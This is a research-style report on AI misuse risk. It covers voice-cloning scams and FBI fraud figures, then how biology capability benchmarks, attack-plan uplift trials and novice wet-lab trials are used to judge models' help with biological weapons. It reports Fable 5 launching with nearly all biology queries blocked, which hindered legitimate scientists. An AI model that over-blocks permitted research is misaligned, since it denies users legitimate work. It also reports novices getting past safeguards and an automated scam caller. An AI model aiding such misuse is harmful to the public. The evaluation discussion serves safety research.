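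Fraudsters have ways around this. The New Hampshire robocall required no conversation. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) attributes the 2019 fraud to voice conversion, which makes one person's speech sound like another's, so the caller can simply talk. Bhatti and colleagues also describe ViKing, an automated scam caller that combines a language model with synthetic speech and persuaded many people in controlled experiments to give away sensitive information.

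The studies mostly use strangers' voices. Lavan and colleagues' listeners had never heard the speakers before the study, but a mother has heard her son speak for years. She may notice an odd phrase or the wrong nickname even if the voice is perfect. However, she has to compare the caller with her memory, while the listeners in the identity test heard the real voice moments earlier.

The victim can also hang up and call back on a number they already have, which works equally well however good the clone is. One woman interviewed for *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) described fake emergency calls to older people she knew. Her family then agreed on code words to confirm that a call for help was real. Urgency helps fraudsters partly because it discourages such checks.

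Cloned voices are sometimes used to deceive software. Some banks identify customers by voice, and forensic laboratories use automatic systems to compare recordings. Cloned voices make these forensic systems much less reliable, according to *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*. Microsoft's own figures may explain why. VALL-E 2's average similarity score on LibriSpeech was 0.643, clearly below real speech from the same collection, but real VCTK speakers averaged only 0.623 with three-second samples. A system with a threshold low enough to accept the average VCTK speaker would also accept the average LibriSpeech clone.

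### What the official figures can isolate

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted complaints involving AI separately for the first time in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of about $893 million, according to PPC Land. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

Most of this money has no clear connection with cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of it to investment scams, which can involve fake profiles, documents and videos as well as voices. Business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier, accounts for just over $30 million, but this figure combines AI-written emails with cloned voices. Business email compromise of every kind totalled $3 billion, according to the complaint centre (IC3).

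The category closest to voice cloning is the distress scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams that involved AI, or about 0.6% of the AI-related total. The true figure could be much higher, because many people never report fraud and some never realise that the voice was synthetic. The reported figure could also include scams that did not use AI. Fraudsters ran this scam for years with human callers, and a victim who has read about voice cloning may assume that a human caller's voice was a clone.

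Complaints also leave out failed calls, so they cannot show how often a cloned voice works or whether it works better than a human actor. Because the FBI did not count AI separately before 2025, its figures cannot show whether voice-cloning fraud rose after systems reached parity on listening tests.

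## Virology questions: models that outscore experts

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to find out whether AI models can solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues published it in April 2025, in *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)*. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, outscoring 94% of the virologists, who averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Unlike the image, speech and translation benchmarks, which measured progress towards useful products, the VCT measured a dangerous capability from the start. Developers soon used it when deciding how to release their models.

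### How the test works

Virologists with doctorates wrote the 322 questions, and other virologists reviewed them. A typical question describes a laboratory problem, often with a photograph, and asks what explains it or what to do next. According to Epoch AI, the questions are meant to be relevant to practical work and impossible to answer by searching the internet. Many depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down.

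Each question comes with several statements, and a person or model scores only by selecting all the true ones and none of the false ones. For example, on a question about why a loaf of bread failed to rise, someone who correctly picked old yeast and a cold kitchen but missed excess salt would get no credit.

This rule stretches the gap between contestants. If someone judges each statement correctly with probability *q*, and a question has *n* statements, then

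chance of a correct answer = *q*^*n*

as long as the judgements are independent. With five statements, a contestant who is right about 74% of them scores about 22%, and one who is right about 85% scores about 44%. A model with twice the experts' score may therefore be only modestly better at judging any one statement. The strict rule has a good rationale, since one mistake can ruin weeks of laboratory work. But a colleague who spots two causes out of three is still helpful, and the test counts that answer as a failure.

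The human baseline is more demanding than most. The virologists saw only questions that matched their expertise, and they could search the internet, though they had limited time and could not use AI. They averaged 22%, even though they work with viruses for a living. This suggests that the test is stricter in some respects than their job, where they can ask a colleague, repeat an experiment or return to a problem the next week. Outscoring them therefore does not make a model a better virologist.

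Models have improved since o3, although the leading ones now score about the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports a score of about 61% for OpenAI's latest flagship model, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra. This score excludes questions the model refused to answer, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it. The model also scored about 61% on VCT-v2, a version that SecureBio designed to be harder to pass through shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain the lead over the experts.

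Differences of a few points between models mean little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it scored 58%, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%. With Anthropic's older software for running the same test, Opus 5 had scored 59% and Mythos 5 56%, so their order reversed although neither model had changed.

### What a virology question leaves out

By the time a problem becomes a test question, someone has noticed it, decided which details matter and taken a clear photograph. A novice at the bench may not realise that something has gone wrong, or may describe the wrong thing to the model. The test also involves no physical work, and no written question can measure what Epoch AI calls "somatic" tacit knowledge, the manual skill that comes from practice. Epoch AI adds that expert virologists do not seem to regard this as a much bigger obstacle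 than the others.

Another obstacle is access to materials and equipment. Virologists quoted by Epoch AI point out that well-equipped laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. But many people already have access to one, and they might lack only the kind of advice that the VCT measures.

Users also differ in how well they can judge an answer. When Anthropic asked experts and non-experts to probe Mythos 5.1, the model tended to give optimistic plans and dismiss practical obstacles, though it readily revised the plans when challenged. Reviewers found figures that were guesses and quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic's science fellows found that they needed their subject knowledge just to ask useful questions.

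A score of 58% therefore means different things for different users. An expert can discard much of the other 42%, but a novice may follow a wrong answer as confidently as a right one. (Trials in which novices do the laboratory work test this directly.)

### When low scores ran out

Developers publish their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. In the early cards, biology tests mostly served to rule out dangerous capabilities. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, did not reach even the company's most conservative thresholds for biological risk, according to Epoch AI.

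Anthropic could no longer rely on low scores with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and switched on its stricter protections. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for that model covers tests including virology questions, long virology tasks, trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model. Epoch AI counted ten biological evaluations for Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

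OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, its label for a model that could help someone with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution. A year later, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the same label to all three models in a new family, including Luna, the cheapest.

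Anthropic now uses the label CB-1 for roughly the same level of help with known chemical and biological weapons. It says it is difficult to be fully confident whether any model passes this threshold, but it treats its recent models as if they do, as a precaution. The protections include automatic filters that check conversations as they happen, limits on who can get an exemption, payments to people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model.

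Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching protections are already in place. Once they are, another high score on the VCT has little effect on how the company releases a model.

### Attack plans written with and without AI

Plan-writing trials come closer to measuring uplift than question benchmarks do. Researchers ask people to plan all or part of a biological attack. Everyone can use the internet, but only some also get an AI model. Experts then grade the plans.

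In January 2024, OpenAI described such a trial of GPT-4 in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to the model. The biologists used a research version that would answer sensitive questions, while the students used the standard version. On a ten-point scale, the model improved the accuracy of the biologists' answers by an average of 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the trial had only about 25 people on each side of each comparison, so it could have missed a real difference, as with Microsoft's translation claim.

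*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, also found no significant difference. Its 36 participants included experts, students and novices, and all the plans had serious flaws. But the participants used public versions of the models and had trouble with refusals, so the trial tested the safeguards of the time as well as the models' knowledge.

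Later trials found larger effects. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, people with only internet access averaged 25%, while those who also had the model averaged 63%, an uplift ratio of about 2.5. A later trial found that Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled the scores of biologists with PhDs. A 2026 trial for Claude Mythos Preview tested 33 biologists with PhDs. Scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. Reviewers considered none of the plans fully workable.

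The falling ratios do not show that newer models help less, because the tasks and participants differed. People with doctorates start from a higher score, which leaves less room for improvement. With a baseline of 0.37 and a maximum of 1, the ratio cannot exceed 2.7 however good the model is.

Epoch AI noticed that the risk threshold in the Opus 4 trial may have been impossible to reach. Anthropic had set a fivefold uplift as the level that would indicate significant additional risk, but five times the baseline of 25% is 125%, and the system card did not specify whether scores could go above 100%. Anthropic also did not publish the marking scheme, so outsiders cannot easily judge what a 63% plan would be missing. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of mistakes in an attack plan would help an attacker fix them. But Epoch AI doubts that this explains every omission, since knowing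 the range of possible scores would hardly help anyone build a weapon.

Counting a plan's critical failures is more informative than scoring it as a percentage. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per plan with that model, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is a real improvement, but one critical failure is enough to make a plan fail, so a team that followed either plan exactly would not succeed. The improvement matters more for people who can find and fix the remaining four failures, which a skilled team might manage but a novice probably would not.

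Like question benchmarks, these trials are better at ruling out danger than at proving it. Graders can tell that a plan with an obvious fatal error will fail, but because nobody carries out the plans, they cannot be sure that one without such an error would succeed.

### What outside reviewers made of the tests

In June 2025, Epoch AI reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI developers. Question benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Meta had published less comprehensive results, and Epoch AI found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any such tests.

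The three most common benchmarks, all public, were the VCT, LAB-Bench and WMDP, and Epoch AI considered the VCT by far the most informative. LAB-Bench tests whether a model would make a good research assistant. In one part, models must find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Its makers designed it partly to help researchers remove such knowledge from models, and many of its questions resemble those in a science quiz.

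LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated by then. Models were still far from a perfect score on the VCT, but the test was already no longer useful for ruling out danger, because o3 had outscored the experts while answering fewer than half the questions correctly.

A saturated benchmark can still contain useful questions. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to find out which tasks still carry information. The method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version,

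chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose one model has an ability of 1, another has an ability of 2, and *a* is 2. On an easy question with a difficulty of −2, both models are right more than 99% of the time, so the question cannot tell them apart. On a question with a difficulty of 1.5, the weaker model is right 27% of the time and the stronger one 73%. An average over many easy questions and a few hard ones would hide most of that difference.

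The RAND study found that many of the benchmark tasks no longer provide new information, but that a set of difficult tasks still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in these difficult tasks, which researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. This weakens the argument that progress in biology must have stalled because scores on familiar tests have levelled off. It doesn't show how much the gains matter for an attack, because the link between the difficult tasks and real risks is still theoretical. Tasks that separate stronger models from weaker ones also may not show which models are dangerous.

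### Is precaution justified?

Epoch AI concluded that the existing evaluations were not strong evidence that language models could help amateurs develop biological weapons, and also that Anthropic was largely justified in switching on stronger protections. A calculation with invented figures shows that these conclusions are compatible.

Suppose a developer believes, before testing, there is a 10% chance its new model could seriously help an attacker. Suppose also that a dangerous model would beat the experts on the test 99% of the time. How much the developer learns from the result then depends on how often a harmless model would also beat the experts.

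| Harmless models that beat the experts | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |

When few harmless models can beat the experts, a high score is alarming. As models improve in general, almost all of them beat the experts, and a high score barely changes the developer's estimate of the danger. Sceptics are right that the score in the bottom row is hardly any evidence of danger. But the developer's estimate is still 10%, and the test can no longer reduce it to a fraction of a percent, because a new model will almost never get a low score.

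The disagreement is then mostly about the starting figure. Someone who thinks the need for physical skill and equipment stops nearly all attackers might put it at one in a thousand, and question-based benchmarks give them little reason to change it. Someone who thinks many people have the equipment and lack only advice will choose a much higher figure. Epoch AI doubts that the sceptics' objections are strong enough to rule out the risk, and suggests that physical laboratory trials are needed to address them.

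Precaution also depends on what it costs. Protections are worth having if

*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *r* is the share of the resulting harm that the protections would prevent, *H* is the expected harm from a dangerous model without protections, and *C* is the cost of the protections. With a 10% chance of danger and protections that prevent half the harm, the harm has to be more than 20 times the cost. A pandemic would easily meet that condition, which is the main argument for acting without proof.

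However, restricting biology queries also hinders legitimate research. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology queries blocked, and later loosened the restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Filters that catch those attackers will therefore also stop many legitimate scientists. Biomedical researchers can now apply for access to Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards than the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

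One developer's precautions also achieve less if an attacker can switch to an unprotected model that is nearly as capable, which reduces *r* in the formula. The silence of half the developers in Epoch AI's review therefore matters more than the exact score of any protected model.

### The higher threshold in late 2026

Now that the lower threshold is treated as crossed, the harder decisions concern new weapons. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold applies to a model that could substitute for one of the world's few leading specialists, allowing a well-resourced team to develop a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting one. OpenAI's highest level, Critical, covers similar capabilities, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical biological capabilities.

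Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It wrote that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In September 2026, Anthropic asked experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help on a scale from 0 (no better than a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The experts generally used a version without safety training, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time. Two chemistry experts considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

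Anthropic also commissioned an exercise in which five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an invented crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that models may be approaching the CB-2 threshold, which concerns whether they can replace specialists.

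Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2, because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and often made mistakes that only an expert would catch. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about that model, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of its weaknesses.

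These decisions depend heavily on human judgement. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. The test has models design RNA sequences and compares their performance with that of 57 skilled people, so even the higher threshold relies partly on a human baseline.

OpenAI has been looking for new measures too. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another test, the model runs several weeks of work on harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. OpenAI does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result in that simulation. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get ideas for new threats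 from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything original.

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it again decided that the model was below CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic reached it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, and he asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

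The system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes illustrate the difficulty. In a planning exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without it. These are estimates, and no comparison group attempted the task without the model. No team's plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model's help may be growing rapidly without yet adding up to a workable plan, and Anthropic has not specified how to weigh the estimates of help against the feasibility scores.

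Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and that their capabilities will then jump suddenly. "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance," he writes. The feasibility scores reduce this risk somewhat, because experts should rate a model's plans well above 3 if it suddenly became much better at planning. SecureBio also found no distinct jump for GPT-6.2 Astra on its biology benchmarks, where some scores rose and others fell.

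Mowshowitz's concern is stronger when the jump comes from users rather than from the model. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra four days after receiving access, and OpenAI released the model about two and a half weeks later. Millions of people then had months to discover better ways to use it. If one of them found a reliable way to make the model check its own guesses, for example, much of Anthropic's case for staying below CB-2 would weaken, even though the model and its published scores would be the same.

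## Novices with AI help: test questions against laboratory work

A virology question tests whether a model can give the right answer, but misuse involves a person who has to get the information from the model and act on it. Two studies from February 2026 tested similar models, all from mid-2025, with people who had little or no laboratory experience. In one, novices answered biology questions and were several times as accurate with AI as without it. In the other, novices spent eight weeks in a wet lab, and those with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those without it.

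### Novices answering questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had novices work through eight sets of biology tasks on a computer. Some had only ordinary web search, while others could also question several AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

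AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a later review, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and odds are not the same as accuracy:

odds = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. At 5% the odds are about 0.05, and at 18% they are about 0.22, which is roughly four times as high. Accuracy itself rose about three and a half times, and that is the number to compare with the uplift ratios from other trials. It is still a large effect. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.6 to 6.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

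On questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists had scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31.0% for experts. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but on the fourth, a test of molecular biology, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

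These parity claims are about a person working with a model, and they depend on the same choices as any other parity claim. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, while novices with and without AI had up to an hour and a half. The novices without AI did far worse than the experts, so extra time alone cannot explain why the novices with AI did better than the experts, though it may explain part of their lead.

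The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who overrules a more accurate model on a multiple-choice test will usually lose marks, and Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

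Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, was an exception. Novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. This could mean that people and models complement each other on such questions. However, a few participants found the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for that test early.

### Ten people and one long task

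Much of this evidence comes from only ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, who answered all the questions in six of the eight task sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, which helps to separate the effect of AI from differences in ability. But ten people cannot represent novices in general, however many questions they answer. (Microsoft's translation test had a similar problem, with many ratings but few different sentences.) Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks, usually one each.

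AI helped on all of the eight tasks except the long-form one, in which fifteen people worked through a multi-part virology design problem. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This task is arguably closer than a multiple-choice question to what an attacker would have to do, so the lack of a gain might suggest that uplift shrinks as tasks get longer.

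The task had flaws that make this hard to judge. The researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it, which is something AI does well. They also left a required instruction out of the participants' version and had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one part. This affected both groups equally, so it mainly undermines the comparison with the models working alone. Two of those models also refused most or all of the questions. With so few participants, the study could have missed even a sizeable benefit.

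AI also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. Participants who said they were 100% sure of an answer were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% of the time without it.

The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 were not much of an obstacle, but the measure is weak because it relies on what participants happened to write in their comments, and some questions may have resembled ordinary requests for laboratory help.

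### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the laboratory study in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest randomised controlled trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, while the 77 in the AI group could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers chose these models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

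Most participants were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Before the random assignment, everyone received four hours of training in using AI models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The instructions gave only the goal of each task, so participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help.

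The five tasks together represent the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine them into anything dangerous. Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Staff checked whether each sample met the criteria for success without knowing which group it came from. The success rates below for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

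| Task | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row shows the main outcome measure, which the researchers had specified in advance. Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group.

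The clearest benefit was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded more often, needed fewer attempts and finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 90% of the sessions (80% against 63%, P = 0.025). This evidence is suggestive rather than firm, because the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks and tested only for a benefit from AI, which makes significance easier to reach.

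### What nine successes can show

From pilot work, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks were much harder for novices than expected, and hardly anyone succeeded, so a few people could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, and AI would have appeared to help.

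The researchers calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The result is therefore poor evidence that AI made no difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

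The trial is better at ruling out a very large effect. A fivefold uplift, the level Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign in its plan-writing trial for Claude Opus 4, lies well outside the interval.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. For the whole core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it uses far more of the evidence.

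The three tasks were not independent, unlike the six steps in this report's earlier calculation, so the benefit of 1.42 per task cannot simply be multiplied to give nearly 3 over all three. If the tasks had been independent, the success rates in the table would imply that about 1% of the internet group and 2% of the AI group completed all three. The real figures were several times higher because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. This was partly because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce a virus. The rest presumably reflects talent or persistence, which a model does not supply.

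The AI group also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI reached each step except the last step of joining DNA. These 21 results are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allowed for this gave an 81% to 96% probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success, or might get stuck at the same final steps.

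Real misuse would be harder than the trial in some ways and easier in others. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials that the trial provided, and carry the work through from beginning to end. But an attacker could also work longer hours, study at home and ask a friend with laboratory experience. The five people who completed the core tasks without AI show that some beginners can learn these techniques from the internet alone, at least when someone else provides the laboratory.

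One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members benefit from a finding of little uplift. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered the main comparison in advance and graded samples blind, which left little room to influence the result.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports median forecasts for the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

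| Forecasters | Internet group | AI group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Every group overestimated both the novices and the AI. The virologists overestimated them the most, perhaps because the beginners they know have had teachers. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

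Yet the virologists' two forecasts imply an uplift ratio of 1.3, almost the same as the statistical model's estimate for the core sequence. They badly overestimated how many novices would succeed but may have been about right on how much AI would help. The superforecasters came closer on the success rates but expected AI to double them, so they may have been less accurate about its effect.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that human activity, deliberate or accidental, would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The modest change seems reasonable, because beginners are only one possible source of an outbreak and the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI.

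### A small trial at Los Alamos

An earlier pilot points weakly in the other direction. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a wet lab. Their task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five people could use only the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model.

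On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in ChatGPT's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished, and tests confirmed that the protein was present for three with ChatGPT and two without. Staff gave hints to people who were stuck, which probably helped the internet group catch up and makes the final totals hard to interpret.

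Romero-Severson and colleagues give their observations as much weight as the scores. In preparatory work, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could process images and speak. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The text version used in the trial seemed to avoid this error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. Neither problem would show up in a written benchmark, because answering the questions doesn't require the model to look at a particular machine or the user to find one useful line in several pages of advice.

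The researchers conclude that such trials should focus on how AI changes people's behaviour rather than on statistical significance. This makes sense with ten participants, but watching people closely cannot replace comparing success rates, because someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know roughly how much it helps people as well as how it helps them.

### Is hands-on skill the barrier?

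Test scores and laboratory results may differ because novices lack tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues describe tacit knowledge, together with specialised expertise, as historically one of the most important barriers to biological weapons. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better answers from a model will not help novices much.

Some of the trial evidence supports this view. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean, which text does badly. Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in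 the laboratory.

Hands-on skill explains the differences between tasks less well. Growing cells depends heavily on touch, cleanliness and a trained eye, yet more than half the internet group managed it, and it was the task where AI seemed to help most. Joining DNA involves choices that a person can make at a computer before starting the lab work, yet it was the one task where the AI group did slightly worse. If hands-on skill were the whole explanation, AI should have helped more with joining DNA and less with growing cells.

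In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. SecureBio estimates that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and that the much harder expert skills make the barrier look higher than it is.

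In support, Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022, and that thousands of students enter a genetic engineering competition each year. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills, but most of them had teachers, proper equipment and no need for secrecy. Active Site's trial is a better test because nobody taught the participants the techniques. It supports the argument up to a point, since most participants learned to grow cells within eight weeks, but fewer than a fifth completed either of the other core tasks. This suggests that novices can learn basic techniques quickly and still fail at longer procedures.

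This leaves open how much expert skill a dangerous project would need. Basic skills may be enough if everything goes according to the instructions, but a novice who meets an unusual failure needs judgement that takes years to develop, or a model that can supply it.

### Poor questions and wrong answers

Novices may also get less out of a model than experts do, because they describe problems less precisely and miss wrong answers. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although many laboratory problems are easier to show than to describe. In the question-answering study, models usually scored higher alone than when novices used them, which also fits this explanation.

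But people who used AI more or uploaded more pictures were not significantly more successful at growing cells. People who were struggling may have used AI more, so the extra use may still have helped. Even so, the result suggests that simply encouraging people to ask more questions would not have changed much.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site found no sign of this among its participants, but almost all of them had very little laboratory experience, so the trial could hardly have detected it. Neither study tested whether AI could take biology students and junior technicians past the point where they would normally need an expert. This is a serious gap in the assessment of misuse, because these groups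 far outnumber virologists.

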